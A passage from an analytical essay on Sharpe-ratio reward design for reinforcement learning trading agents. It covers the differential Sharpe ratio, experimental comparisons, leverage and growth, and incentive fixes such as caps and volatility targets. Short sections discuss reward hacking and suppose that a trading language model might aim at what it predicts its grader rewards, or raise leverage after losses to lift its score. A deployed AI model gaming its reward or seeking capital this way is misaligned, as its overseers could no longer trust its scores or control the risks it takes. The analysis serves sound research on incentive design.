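Money profit and log growth add up from step to step, but the Sharpe ratio of a long period is neither the sum nor the average of the ratios of its parts. The invented $1 million fund had monthly excess returns of 2%, −2%, 4%, 1%, −1% and 2%. Its ratio is 0.53 for each three-month half but 0.5 for all six months, because the fund took twice as much risk in the first half as in the second.

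A designer could give the agent the whole Sharpe ratio as a single reward at the end of the episode. This rewards the right thing, but the agent gets no sign of which of its hundreds of decisions helped. Another option is to recompute the ratio after every step and use the change as the reward. These rewards add up to the final ratio, but each new return affects the ratio less and less, because the ratio is computed from the whole history. After 1,000 days, the next day's return makes up only about a thousandth of the average. The ratio is also undefined at the start, because a single return has a standard deviation of zero.

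### Deriving the differential Sharpe ratio

Moody and Saffell use averages that gradually forget the past, so every new return carries the same weight when it arrives. Write A for the running average of returns, B for the running average of squared returns, and η for a small positive number. After a return R, the averages become

new A = A + ηΔA, where ΔA = R − A

new B = B + ηΔB, where ΔB = R² − B.

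*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2026) sets η to about 1/252 because a year has about 252 trading days. A return from a year ago then counts for about 37% as much as today's.

Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the running Sharpe ratio is

S = A / (B − A²)^(1/2).

To see how much the latest return changed S, treat the updated ratio as a function of η:

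S(η) = (A + ηΔA) / (B + ηΔB − (A + ηΔA)²)^(1/2).

When η is small, S(η) is approximately S + ηD, where D is the slope of this function at η = 0. Differentiating gives

D = ΔA / (B − A²)^(1/2) − A(ΔB − 2AΔA) / (2(B − A²)^(3/2)),

and putting both terms over the same denominator gives the differential Sharpe ratio:

D = (BΔA − AΔB/2) / (B − A²)^(3/2).

Each step changes the running ratio by about ηD, so the undiscounted rewards over an episode add up to roughly the total change in the ratio divided by η. The agent therefore earns rewards for raising the ratio. Once it has settled on a strategy and the averages have caught up, its average reward is close to zero, however good the strategy is.

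### The same formula in standard deviations

The formula is easier to understand in different units. Write σ for the running standard deviation (B − A²)^(1/2), and z for the number of standard deviations between the latest return and the running average, so z = (R − A)/σ. Then

ΔA = σz

ΔB = 2Aσz + σ²(z² − 1)

B = A² + σ².

Putting these into D, the terms in A²σz cancel, leaving

D = z − S(z² − 1)/2.

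The reward is the latest return, measured in standard deviations, minus a penalty for returns far from the average in either direction. The penalty is larger when the running Sharpe ratio is higher.

Constant leverage has no effect on D. If the agent had always held twice as much, R, A and σ would all double, and z and S would not change. This assumes that leverage stayed the same over the whole period the averages cover, and that R is an excess return. Sood and colleagues treat the riskless rate as zero, so their raw and excess returns are equal.

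When A is positive, D is highest at z = 1/S, where the return is A + σ²/A, or B/A. With an average return of 1% and a standard deviation of 4%, S is 0.25 and D peaks at a return of 17%.

| Latest return | z | D |
|---|---|---|
| −15% | −4 | −5.9 |
| −3% | −1 | −1.0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 17% | 4 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 7.25 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 9.75 | −2.0 |

A gain of 30% earns the same reward as a gain of 4%, and a gain of 40% earns less reward than a loss of 3%. Steinmeister (2019), in *Less is more*, calls this the main drawback of the differential Sharpe ratio. The return at which the reward peaks can also be written as A(1 + 1/S²), the same formula as the cap on gains in the last section.

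The return at which the reward peaks depends on the agent's own past returns. Suppose a strategy earns 1% per period with a standard deviation of 4%. If the agent has always run it at a leverage of 1 (without borrowing), the reward peaks at a return of 17%, and a leverage of 1 also gives the highest expected reward in the next period. If the agent has always used a leverage of 2, the peak is at 34%, and the leverage with the highest expected reward is 2. The reward therefore encourages the agent to keep taking the same level of risk.

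If A is negative, the curve turns upside down, and a wider spread of returns raises the expected reward. An untrained agent that loses money on average therefore has an incentive to take more risk as long as A stays negative.

Small changes to the formula can have large effects. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses z − Sz²/2, leaving out the constant S/2, and adds a penalty whenever the account falls further below its previous high. Leaving out the constant does not change which return is best in the current step, but it does change the average reward. When a strategy's returns are stable, z averages zero and z² averages one, so the full formula averages zero and the shortened one averages −S/2. The higher S is, the lower the agent's average reward at each step. Without discounting, these negative rewards would outweigh the reward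 for raising S in an episode several times longer than the period the averages cover.

### A weak signal about risk

The peak matters less when agents trade daily. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has a daily ratio of about 0.063, so D peaks at a return about 16 standard deviations above the average. For ordinary daily returns, D is almost a straight line. A return 2 standard deviations above the average scores 1.9, and one 3 standard deviations above scores 2.7.

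The agent may therefore have trouble learning to limit its risk. If it doubles its usual position for one day, its expected reward falls by about 0.03, but its actual reward typically changes by about 1, up or down, depending on the market. By a rough calculation, it would take 16 years of daily data to distinguish the average effect from luck.

An experiment with natural gas futures is consistent with this, although its reward may not have been the differential version. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that earlier agents rewarded with profit and loss performed poorly, while agents given a reward based on the Sharpe ratio performed much better but did not become risk-averse. The paper suggests that the Sharpe ratio helped mainly by putting rewards on a common scale, since it resembles a z-score, the number of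 standard deviations between a value and its average. For daily trading, D is also close to a z-score.

### The 1998 experiment

Moody and Saffell tested the differential Sharpe ratio on monthly data from 1950 to 1994. Each month, their system could buy the S&P 500 index of large American companies, bet against it, or stay out. Its inputs were 84 financial and economic series, and every change of position cost 0.5%. For each year from 1970 to 1994, they retrained the system on the previous 20 years and then tested it on that year's unseen data.

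They compared two learning algorithms. Recurrent reinforcement learning adjusts the policy directly, in whatever direction would have raised the latest reward, and includes the previous position among the inputs because changing it costs money. Q-learning instead estimates the future rewards that each possible action will lead to. Moody and Saffell trained 30 systems with the recurrent method and 10 with Q-learning, and took a majority vote within each group. The annual Sharpe ratios over the 25 years were:

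| Strategy | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Holding the index throughout | 0.34 |
| Q-learning | 0.63 |
| Recurrent reinforcement learning | 0.83 |

Both groups also ended with more money than they would have made by holding the index. Moody and Saffell attribute this mainly to periods when the systems avoided large stock market losses or earned high interest on Treasury bills. For example, the recurrent systems bet against the index during the oil shock of 1974 and the crash of 1987, but they missed the fall of 1991.

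Chance shifts an annual Sharpe ratio measured over 25 years by about 0.2, so the gap between the two learning methods is weak evidence that one is better. The gap between 0.34 and 0.83 is more convincing. But the experiment had no comparison group rewarded for profit, so we can't tell whether the Sharpe-based reward was responsible.

It also could not show how much risk an agent with this reward would choose to take. The systems reinvested their profits, but every position was the same size relative to their wealth, so they could choose only whether to bet on a rise or a fall.

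### Learning from the exact ratio

The differential Sharpe ratio is an approximation because it tracks a ratio that gives recent returns more weight, and it omits terms in higher powers of η. Researchers have recently tried to optimize the ordinary Sharpe ratio directly.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the plain return as the reward at each step and changes how the algorithm combines the rewards. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the sum of future rewards. In this paper, the critic instead predicts a small set of statistics from which the algorithm can compute a Sharpe ratio. One suitable set is the number of future returns, their sum, and the sum of their squares.

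In the fund example, the returns after the third month are 1%, −1% and 2%. Measured in percentage points, the three statistics for these returns are 3, 2 and 6. Adding the third month's return of 4% gives 4, 6 and 22, and adding the first two months' returns gives 6, 6 and 30. The average is therefore 6/6 = 1, the variance is 30/6 − 1² = 4, and the ratio is 1/2, as before.

The calculation runs backwards from the end, so the score at each step is the Sharpe ratio of future returns only. An agent trained this way therefore has no reason to bet less after gains to protect its record, or more after losses to repair it, as the agent in the four-quarter example did.

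Tang and colleagues compared three methods on a simulated portfolio of the 11 sectors of the S&P 500. They trained five agents with each method, using different random seeds, and tested them on each year from 2012 to 2021. The method that uses the change in the Sharpe ratio as the reward comes from earlier work by Nägele and colleagues.

| Training method | Average Sharpe ratio in testing | Standard deviation |
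|---|---|---|
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Change in the ratio at each step | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Recursive aggregation | 1.12 | 0.92 |

It is unclear whether the exact ratio has any advantage, even though it appears far better here, because the comparison depends on how well the researchers trained the differential version. Sood and colleagues, who had designed the simulation, trained an agent on the differential Sharpe ratio that scored 1.17 in it over the same ten years. They started each year's training from the best of the previous year's five agents, which may explain some of the difference.

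Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) take a more theoretical approach in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. If those probabilities are known, their algorithm is guaranteed to find the policy with the highest Sharpe ratio.

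They start from the fact that the squared ratio plus one equals the average squared reward divided by the variance. Write r for the reward at each step, E[r²] for its average square, and κ for a guess at this quotient. The algorithm finds the policy that maximizes

E[r²] − κ × variance.

If the guess was too low, the new policy has a higher quotient, which becomes the next guess. The algorithm stops when the guess no longer changes.

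The variance is also hard to optimize because it depends on the policy's own average reward, which is unknown until the policy is chosen. Ma and colleagues replace that average with a trial value y. Each trial then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r² − κ(r − y)², and the algorithm searches over y.

Ma and colleagues give a worked example with three states and three actions in each. The first round of the algorithm selects a policy with an average reward of 6.17 per step and a standard deviation of 2.19, for a ratio of 2.8. The final policy has an average of 4.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, for a ratio of 9.9. The average reward is about a quarter lower, but rewards are much steadier. They also prove that, in general, when the search starts from κ = 0, each improvement in the ratio comes with a lower average reward.

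A Sharpe maximizer that cannot borrow may therefore earn less than an agent that maximizes its average reward. This conclusion does not cover agents that can borrow, and the method has not established anything about real markets, where nobody knows the transition probabilities.

### Comparing rewards

Steinmeister compared three rewards by training otherwise similar recurrent learners like those of 1998, which traded the S&P 500 and Treasury bills. The rewards were the return, the differential Sharpe ratio and the differential downside deviation ratio, which counts only losses as risk. He expected the two risk-adjusted rewards to produce steadier strategies, but the learners trained on returns performed most consistently.

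Liu and Yang made a similar comparison with modern algorithms. Their agents chose monthly weights for 200 large American stocks and were tested on data from 2000 to 2020. The rewards were log returns, the differential Sharpe ratio and the differential downside deviation ratio. With the last of these, the reward for a positive return R is (R − A/2)/DD, where DD is the running downside deviation. This reward increases linearly with R, so unlike the differential Sharpe ratio it has no peak.

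They trained agents on each reward with two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Their formula for compound return gives the gain over the whole test period.

| Algorithm | Reward | Compound return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Log return | 24.58% | 0.94 |
| PPO | Differential Sharpe ratio | 6.29% | 0.41 |
| PPO | Differential downside deviation ratio | 22.62% | 0.85 |
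| DDPG | Log return | 6.25% | 0.42 |
| DDPG | Differential Sharpe ratio | −0.89% | 0.03 |
| DDPG | Differential downside deviation ratio | 8.23% | 0.62 |

The agents rewarded for their Sharpe ratio ended with the lowest Sharpe ratio under both algorithms. Liu and Yang conclude that the log return is always the best reward, but in their own results the downside measure did better with DDPG. If the ratios are annual, luck alone could move each by about 0.2, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.85 is weak evidence. The differential Sharpe ratio's poor results are more striking because they appear with both algorithms.

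Liu and Yang suggest that log returns worked best because the agents' inputs were closely related to returns, which made the connection between input and reward easier to learn. If so, the Sharpe-rewarded agents may have had lower growth because they learned less, rather than because they had a weaker incentive to grow capital. If they had learned to trade growth for safety, they should at least have had a higher Sharpe ratio.

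Sood and colleagues compared two ways of maximizing the Sharpe ratio. One was an agent trained on the differential Sharpe ratio. The other was a mean-variance optimizer, a conventional program that estimated the sectors' average returns and risks from the last 60 days and chose the portfolio with the highest estimated Sharpe ratio. The figures below are averages over ten one-year tests, except for the largest fall, which is the worst in any test.

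| | Trained agent | Mean-variance optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Annual volatility | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 33.0% | 33.0% |

Each test began with $100,000, so the trained agent finished with about $112,000 on average and the optimizer with about $106,500. The agent also changed its portfolio less. During the market fall of March 2020, the optimizer's average daily change in holdings was nearly twice the agent's. The simulation had no trading costs, so the lower turnover did not contribute to the agent's results, though it would have been an advantage in a real market.

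Other researchers have combined the Sharpe ratio with further goals or replaced it. *Eliciting ESG Preferences for Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Optimization* (Dispoto, Restelli and Ventre, 2026) adds the differential Sharpe ratio to companies' environmental, social and governance scores. The weights on these terms are among the agent's inputs, so one agent can serve managers with different priorities.

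*Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) trains its agent in a simulation built from historical prices, so the reward can use prices from later days. The reward calculation finds the portfolio with the best Sharpe ratio over the coming days and penalizes the agent according to how far its average return falls below that portfolio's.

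*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (Srivastava, Aryan and Singh, 2025) argues that any single measure, including the Sharpe ratio, is open to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the designer wanted. The paper's reward combines the annualized return with a penalty for downside risk and two measures of performance relative to the market. All four terms are size-invariant, but the annualized return is not leverage-invariant, so including it can restore an incentive to borrow that the Sharpe ratio had removed.

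### Leverage and accumulation in the experiments

None of the main experiments allowed an agent with a Sharpe-based reward to choose its leverage. Moody and Saffell fixed the size of every position, and Steinmeister ruled out leveraged positions. Sood and colleagues' agents could only divide their capital among the sectors and cash, and Tang and colleagues used the same simulation. Liu and Yang's agents could bet against stocks, but their long and short positions each always added up to 100%. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* includes an environment for trading with borrowed money (on margin), but it uses a different reward.

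These restrictions exclude the case that matters most for accumulation, in which the agent chooses its own leverage. In theory, a Sharpe maximizer is indifferent to constant leverage. An experiment could test this by training many agents with different random seeds, allowing them to borrow, and recording the leverage each one settles on. If the agents are indifferent, their leverage should vary widely across seeds.

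The studies did not measure whether agents seek capital either. Several report final wealth, but an agent that trades well may end up rich whatever its goal. A better test would offer the agent extra capital in exchange for a slightly lower score, or let it prevent a withdrawal. In Sood and colleagues' simulation, the account was reset to $100,000 at the start of each yearly test, and the agent could get more money only by trading.

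### Does a trained agent want its reward?

The arguments about incentives in this and earlier sections treat the reward as the agent's goal. But the training algorithm only uses the reward to adjust the policy, and the resulting policy may pursue something else, or may not pursue anything in a meaningful sense.

Sood and colleagues' agent is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Its inputs are its current portfolio, the last 60 days of returns for each sector, and three measures of market volatility. It does not receive the running averages A and B, so it has no direct information about its own Sharpe ratio or the return at which its reward would peak. It has presumably learned which portfolios tend to do well after certain market patterns. We can explain this behavior without supposing that the agent wants a high Sharpe ratio.

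A large language model that trades is a harder case because it already has a concept of the Sharpe ratio and can reason about how its trainers will score it. Training might teach it to aim for whatever it predicts its grader will reward.

Whether such a model preferred to have more money would then depend on what it believed about the grader. While it believed that the grader used the Sharpe ratio, it would have no direct reason to prefer a larger account. If its owners then deployed it at a firm, and it believed the firm judged traders by profit, it might start trying to accumulate money, even though its rewards in training had never depended on the size of the account.

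A model might also learn to value money itself. When an agent cannot borrow, a strategy with a higher average return often has a higher Sharpe ratio too, so training may do little to distinguish an agent that pursues profit from one that pursues a good ratio. To separate them, a designer would have to include situations where the two goals conflict, such as a choice between a small, steady gain and a larger one with a lower Sharpe ratio.

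## Can leverage bring growth back?

Leverage largely determines how fast an account grows, but none of the agents with a Sharpe-based reward in these experiments could choose its own. A strategy with a high Sharpe ratio may grow an account slowly without borrowing and very fast with it, and its Sharpe ratio is the same either way. Whoever sets the leverage can therefore bring growth back. An agent that could set its own leverage might also bring it back, because borrowing more after losses raises its Sharpe ratio. If the agent is instead scored on the return on its own capital, borrowing raises its score at any time.

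### Growth as a function of leverage

A strategy has expected annual return μ and volatility σ (the standard deviation of its annual returns), and the riskless rate is r. With leverage f, the account's expected return is r + f(μ − r), because each dollar of positions adds the strategy's excess return.

The account grows more slowly than this, because a loss does more damage than an equal gain repairs. Brockwell (2021), in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, gives the example of a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain, which leaves an investor down 1%. With twice the leverage, a 20% loss and a 20% gain leave the investor down 4%. For a small return x, the log return is about x − x²/2, and the average of x² is about f²σ². Log growth is therefore

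G(f) = r + f(μ − r) − f²σ²/2.

The benefit of leverage grows in proportion to f, but the cost grows with its square. Growth is highest where the slope, μ − r − fσ², is zero:

f* = (μ − r)/σ²

G(f*) = r + S²/2, where S = (μ − r)/σ is the Sharpe ratio.

This is Kelly's criterion for an investor who adjusts positions continuously. Thorp (2006) points out in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that, for a given riskless rate, the best growth depends only on the Sharpe ratio. Doubling the ratio quadruples the best growth above the riskless rate. Half the best leverage gives three quarters of the best growth above the riskless rate, and twice the best leverage gives none.

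Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of only 1% a year, so its expected excess return is also 1%. The riskless rate is 4%.

| Leverage | Volatility | Log growth per year | Median value of $1 million after 10 years | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.0% | $1.6 million | 1 |
| 20 | 20% | 22% | $9.0 million | 1 |
| 100 | 100% | 54% | $221 million | 1 |
| 200 | 200% | 4% | $1.5 million | 1 |

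The ratio in the last column applies to returns over short periods, such as a day. An agent rewarded for it has no preference among these accounts.

Thorp does a similar calculation for shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, assuming an expected return of 20%, a volatility of 15% and a riskless rate of 6%. Over 30 years, the median investor who did not borrow would multiply the starting capital by 288. With a leverage of 2 the multiple would be 6,974, and with the best leverage, about 6.2, it would be 2.9 million. Thorp advises against that much leverage because prices can jump. The S&P 500 fell about 20% in one day in October 1987, and at a leverage of 6.2 a fall of about 16% would wipe out the investor.

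### The strategy a growth maximizer would borrow to enlarge

A wilder strategy than the quiet one in the table might have an expected excess return of 10% and a volatility of 20%. Its Sharpe ratio would be only 0.5, but without borrowing it would grow by 12% a year, compared with 5% for the quiet one. An agent that wants growth and cannot borrow would therefore choose the wilder strategy. If borrowing is cheap and unlimited, the agent would choose the quiet one instead, because the wilder strategy can never grow faster than 16.5% a year, which it reaches at a leverage of 2.5, and the quiet one starts to exceed that rate at a leverage of about 13.4.

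So when investors can borrow without limits or extra charges, a growth maximizer looks for the same strategy as a Sharpe maximizer. The reason comes from Tobin (1958). In *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk*, he considered an investor who divides money between cash and several risky assets and wants the least variance for a given expected return. He proved that the best mixes all hold the risky assets in the same proportions. An investor who wants more return holds more of every risky asset and less cash. Economists call this the separation result because the investor can choose the mix of risky assets separately from the amount of risk.

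Tobin assumed that investors could not borrow, but Sharpe shows in *Portfolios of Two Assets* that the same reasoning applies when they can borrow at the riskless rate.

Brockwell shows that the growth-optimal portfolio is one of these multiples. Suppose two assets move independently, one with an expected excess return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the other with 2% and 10%. The growth maximizer divides each asset's expected excess return by its variance, so it holds 100% of its capital in the first asset and 200% in the second. A Sharpe maximizer also holds $2 of the second for every $1 of the first, but its Sharpe ratio is 0.28 whether it invests a tenth of its capital or ten times as much as it has.

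A firm could therefore train an agent on the Sharpe ratio, multiply all its positions by 20, and have a system that grows capital. The agent's indifference to growth would not slow that growth. The multiplier might come from a risk manager, another program, or a setting that the agent controls.

*MadEvolve* (2026), in which language models rewrite trading code over many rounds, shows that larger positions can easily be mistaken for better trading, and uses the Sharpe ratio to tell them apart. In one run, the ratio rose by only 0.02 on the data used in the search. The paper attributes most of that run's improvement on those data to larger positions, though it judges the improvement on new data to be genuine. In three other runs, the ratio rose by between 1.69 and 4.04, which a constant increase in position size could not have produced.

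### Borrowing more after a bad record

Leverage that changes over time does affect the Sharpe ratio. Some of these changes reflect skill, as when the code in *MadEvolve* learned to take larger positions when its signals were stronger. But an agent can also raise its ratio by adjusting leverage in response to its own past results, even when those results carry no information about the future.

Goetzmann and colleagues consider a manager partway through an evaluation period. Write h for the average excess return so far, Sh for the Sharpe ratio so far, and S* for the best ratio the manager can achieve from now on. The future returns will have a ratio of S* at any constant leverage, so the only question is how large to make them. If h is positive, the manager gets the highest ratio for the whole period by aiming for an average excess return of

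h × (1 + 1/Sh²) / (1 + 1/S*²).

The formula is easier to follow in terms of squared returns. For any series of returns, 1 + 1/S² is the average squared return divided by the square of the average return, and the manager wants to minimize this quotient over the whole period. Raising future leverage by 1% raises the future's contribution to the average return by 1% and its contribution to the average squared return by about 2%. Because the quotient squares the average return, the two effects cancel when the future supplies the same share of the average return as of the average squared return. The formula gives the target at which this happens.

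Suppose the past volatility was 15% and S* is 0.6:

| Average excess return so far | Sharpe ratio so far | Best target from now on | Volatility this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13 | 30% | 51% |
| 6% | 0.40 | 11.5% | 19% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 8.6% | 14% |
| 14% | 0.93 | 8.0% | 13% |

A manager with a poor record should more than triple the fund's volatility, while one with an excellent record should reduce it a little. The manager with the excellent record should still keep trading, because stopping would add a run of zero excess returns, which would lower the average and usually increase the spread around it.

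Suppose 40% of the evaluation period has passed and the average return so far is 2%. If the manager keeps volatility at 15%, the expected Sharpe ratio for the whole period is about 0.40. Aiming for an average return of 30% over the remaining time raises it to about 0.45. It also raises future log growth from about 8 to 18 percentage points above the riskless rate, if these are annual figures and the manager can trade continuously. That is nearly the highest growth a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 can achieve, so trying to repair a poor record leads the manager to trade almost like a growth maximizer.

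If the average so far is negative, the formula no longer applies and the ratio keeps rising with leverage, because future gains and losses become so large that past returns hardly matter. With an average of −2% so far, keeping volatility at 15% gives a ratio of about 0.29 for the whole period. Doubling volatility gives 0.37, quadrupling it gives 0.41, and unlimited leverage would give 0.43. The first doubling brings most of the gain, but the score gives the manager no reason to stop there. Too much leverage does reduce growth, however. With a ratio of 0.6, log growth is highest at a volatility of 60%, and above 120% the account grows more slowly than Treasury bills.

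The ratio of 0.43 is the same however bad the past was, so a bad start does only limited harm, while a good start still helps. Goetzmann and colleagues compare this to owning an option and conclude that a manager should want volatile results early in the period.

In the four-quarter example of Cvitanić and colleagues, the agent aims for a last-quarter return of 6.29% after three losses and 0.88% after three gains. Trading costs probably would not prevent this behavior. Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that gaming can substantially affect popular measures even when transaction costs are high.

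It is less clear that human managers act this way to raise their Sharpe ratios. Goetzmann and colleagues cite some evidence that hedge fund managers took more risk when they were behind other funds, but not when they were behind a fixed benchmark. A manager trying to raise a Sharpe ratio would respond to the fund's own returns, whatever other funds had earned, so this evidence better fits the explanation that managers were competing for investors.

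### Nothing anchors the level of leverage

The differential Sharpe ratio, as the last section's example showed, rewards an agent for keeping its usual leverage, and this is true at any level. Recall that A is the running average of returns and B the running average of squared returns. Suppose the agent's strategy is stable and A is positive, and for one period the agent takes k times its usual position. Its return then averages kA and its squared return averages k²B, so ΔA averages (k − 1)A and ΔB averages (k² − 1)B. Putting these into the formula for the reward, which Liu and Yang also use, gives

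expected D = −AB(k − 1)² / (2(B − A²)^(3/2)).

This is highest at k = 1, whether the agent usually borrows nothing or holds 50 times its capital. The formula of Goetzmann and colleagues gives the same result. If the past and future ratios are equal, the best target for the future is the past average.

Changing leverage loses the agent very little reward. When the agent permanently doubles its leverage, the running ratio dips while the averages mix small and large returns, then recovers once the averages have adjusted to the larger returns. The undiscounted rewards during the change add up to roughly zero, because the ratio ends where it started. With discounting, the total is slightly negative, because the penalties come before the recovery.

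An agent's leverage could therefore drift during training for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as random noise or the network's initialization. Each new level would become the norm, and the reward would discourage departures from it. This could lead to high leverage but doesn't make it likely, and downward drift is just as consistent with the reward.

### Return on the agent's own capital

If the score is the plain return on the agent's own capital, the agent has a direct reason to borrow. Suppose its assets earn 5% and its debt costs 3%. With a leverage of 1 it has no debt and earns 5%. With a leverage of 10, each dollar of its own supports $10 of assets and $9 of debt, so it earns

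10 × 5% − 9 × 3% = 23%.

If the agent keeps its profits and these rates hold for ten years, $1 million becomes $1.6 million with a leverage of 1 and $7.9 million with a leverage of 10. The score doesn't depend on the size of the agent's capital, but each extra unit of leverage adds two percentage points to the score, so the agent's quickest way to raise it is to control more assets.

Banks call this measure return on equity, where equity is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. Many banks announce a target for this return. A fixed target can have the perverse effect of making a bank borrow more when borrowing adds less to its return. In the example, a bank that wants 15% needs a leverage of 6. If competition then reduces the return on its assets from 5% to 4%, each extra unit of leverage adds only one percentage point, and the bank needs a leverage of 12 to reach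 15%.

The bank is also less safe. With a leverage of 6, after paying interest, it loses all its equity if its assets lose about 14% in a year. With a leverage of 12, a loss of only about 6% is enough. The return on equity does not reflect this danger until the loss happens, while a Sharpe ratio would at least include the larger swings in both directions. The extra borrowing also does not raise the Sharpe ratio if the debt costs no more than the riskless rate.

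### Shrinking the capital base

A return is a fraction, so an agent can also raise it by reducing the capital in the denominator. Suppose a company has no debt and $100 million of assets that earn 5%, and its shares trade at the value of those assets. It borrows $50 million at 3% to buy back half of its shares. Its profit falls from $5 million to $3.5 million because it now pays $1.5 million in interest. But its remaining shareholders have only $50 million invested, so the return on equity rises from 5% to 7%.

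The company has less capital of its own but controls as many assets as before, because it has replaced its owners' money with a lender's. A score that encourages an agent to return capital to its owners therefore may not prevent accumulation. Total assets are a better guide than equity to how many resources an agent commands.

Private equity funds can shrink the base by holding investors' money for less time instead of holding less of it. These funds buy companies with their investors' money and sell them some years later. They usually measure performance by the internal rate of return, another name for the money-weighted return, which is calculated from the date investors pay in. A fund can delay that date by buying a company with a bank credit line and asking investors for the money later.

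Suppose a fund buys a company for $100 million and sells it five years later for $145 million, and the credit line charges 5% a year.

| Time on the credit line | Investors pay in | Investors' profit | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $45 million | 7.7% |
| 1 year | $105 million | $40 million | 8.4% |
| 2 years | $110.3 million | $34.8 million | 9.6% |

The investors make less money even though the measured return rises. If the managers receive a performance fee only when the return exceeds 8%, a year on the credit line is enough to earn it. Investors keep their cash for longer, so they may not be worse off overall, but the deal itself is no better. Using the line raises the measured return as long as it costs less than the return the fund would have reported without it.

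A Sharpe ratio is harder to raise by shrinking the capital base. Halving the capital while keeping the same positions doubles every later excess return, just as doubling the leverage would. If the agent halves its capital once, before the evaluation starts, its score doesn't change. If it returns capital to its owner just after a bad start, the later returns carry more weight and the score can improve, as it does with borrowing.

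### Caps on leverage

A designer can cap leverage. Thorp notes that US margin rules limited ordinary investors to an initial leverage of 2. In his Berkshire example, that limit reduces the highest possible log growth from about 50% a year to 29.5%, which is still far above the 18.9% available without borrowing.

A cap on leverage is also a poor limit on risk. With a cap of 2, the less volatile strategy from the first table can reach a volatility of only 2%, while the more volatile one can reach 40%. An agent that wants growth will prefer the more volatile strategy despite its lower Sharpe ratio, so under the cap the growth maximizer and the Sharpe maximizer no longer choose the same strategy. The cap works better with an agent that is indifferent to growth, because that agent has no reason to look for volatile assets to get around it.

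A falling market can also push an agent over its leverage cap. Suppose an agent has a leverage of 2 and the market falls 20% in a day, about as much as it did in the 1987 crash. Each $2 of assets shrinks to $1.60, while the $1 of debt remains. The agent's leverage is now 1.60/0.60, or about 2.7, and it has to sell into a falling market to get back under the cap.

### Volatility targets

A volatility target fixes the amount of risk instead of the amount of borrowing. A program estimates the strategy's volatility and adjusts the positions to keep the account at, say, 10% a year. Writing v for the target, log growth becomes

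r + vS − v²/2.

At a volatility target of 10%, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 grows 9.5 percentage points faster than the riskless rate, and one with a ratio of 2 grows 19.5 points faster. By setting the target, the designer fixes the level of volatility, which the Sharpe ratio leaves open. If the target applies every day, it also stops the agent from taking more risk to repair a bad record.

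But it also stops the agent from taking more risk when opportunities are unusually good. A target for average volatility over a year would allow that, but would again let the agent concentrate its risk in the months after a loss.

A volatility target doesn't limit how much the agent controls either. The quiet strategy needs positions worth ten times its capital to reach 10% volatility. The target also relies on an estimate of volatility, which can be too low for a strategy whose losses are rare or whose reported returns are smooth. A designer could add a leverage cap to limit the positions of quiet strategies, while keeping the target to limit the risk of volatile ones.

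### Charging for exposure

Another approach is to let the agent borrow but charge it interest. Thorp estimates that an investor in the S&P 500 who can borrow at a riskless rate of 6% should use leverage of 2.22, which gives log growth of 11.6% a year. If borrowing costs 8%, the best leverage falls to 1.33 and growth falls to 10.0%, barely above the 9.9% without borrowing.

The charge has a different effect on a Sharpe maximizer, because it lowers the Sharpe ratio of a leveraged portfolio. *Portfolios of Two Assets* also considers an investor who can lend at 6% but must pay 8% to borrow. If the risky asset has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 15%, the Sharpe ratio falls from 0.27 without borrowing to 0.22 with a leverage of 1.5 and 0.20 with a leverage of 2. In principle, even a tiny surcharge would deter an agent that was otherwise indifferent to borrowing, though not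 one with a bad record, because that agent has more to gain from borrowing.

Whether a charge discourages leverage depends on its form. Suppose the designer charges a constant rate c on every dollar of gross exposure, the total value of all positions. The expected excess return becomes f(μ − r − c) and the standard deviation is fσ, so the Sharpe ratio is (μ − r − c)/σ at any leverage, and the agent is as indifferent to leverage as before. To discourage leverage, the charge must apply only above some threshold of exposure or rise faster than the positions do. Market impact has this effect in *MadEvolve*, where costs grow more than proportionally with trade size, so enlarging a strategy can only lower its ratio.

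A constant charge does influence which strategy the agent picks, because it favors volatile assets, which need less exposure for the same risk. A charge of 0.5% of exposure a year lowers the Sharpe ratio of the quiet strategy from 1 to 0.5, but lowers that of a strategy with 20% volatility only from 0.9 to 0.875. The agent would therefore switch to the more volatile strategy.

Taking a share of the agent's profits is even less effective if the designer also refunds the same share of its losses. In Tobin's analysis, a 50% tax of this kind halves both the expected return and the risk of each dollar invested, so the investor doubles the holding and ends up with the same overall return and risk as before. Thorp reaches a similar result for an investor who maximizes growth and is taxed at 45%. The tax multiplies the best leverage by 1.82 and reduces growth only by its share of the riskless interest.

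The separation result suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the agent chooses only the proportions of its risky assets and its owner decides how much to invest in the whole mix. The agent could then neither borrow to repair its record nor drift towards high leverage. It could still affect risk by filling the portfolio with volatile assets or options, in which case the owner would have to adjust the amount invested. The account's growth would depend on how much the owner wanted it to grow.

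## What reasons to gain or shed capital remain when the score ignores it?

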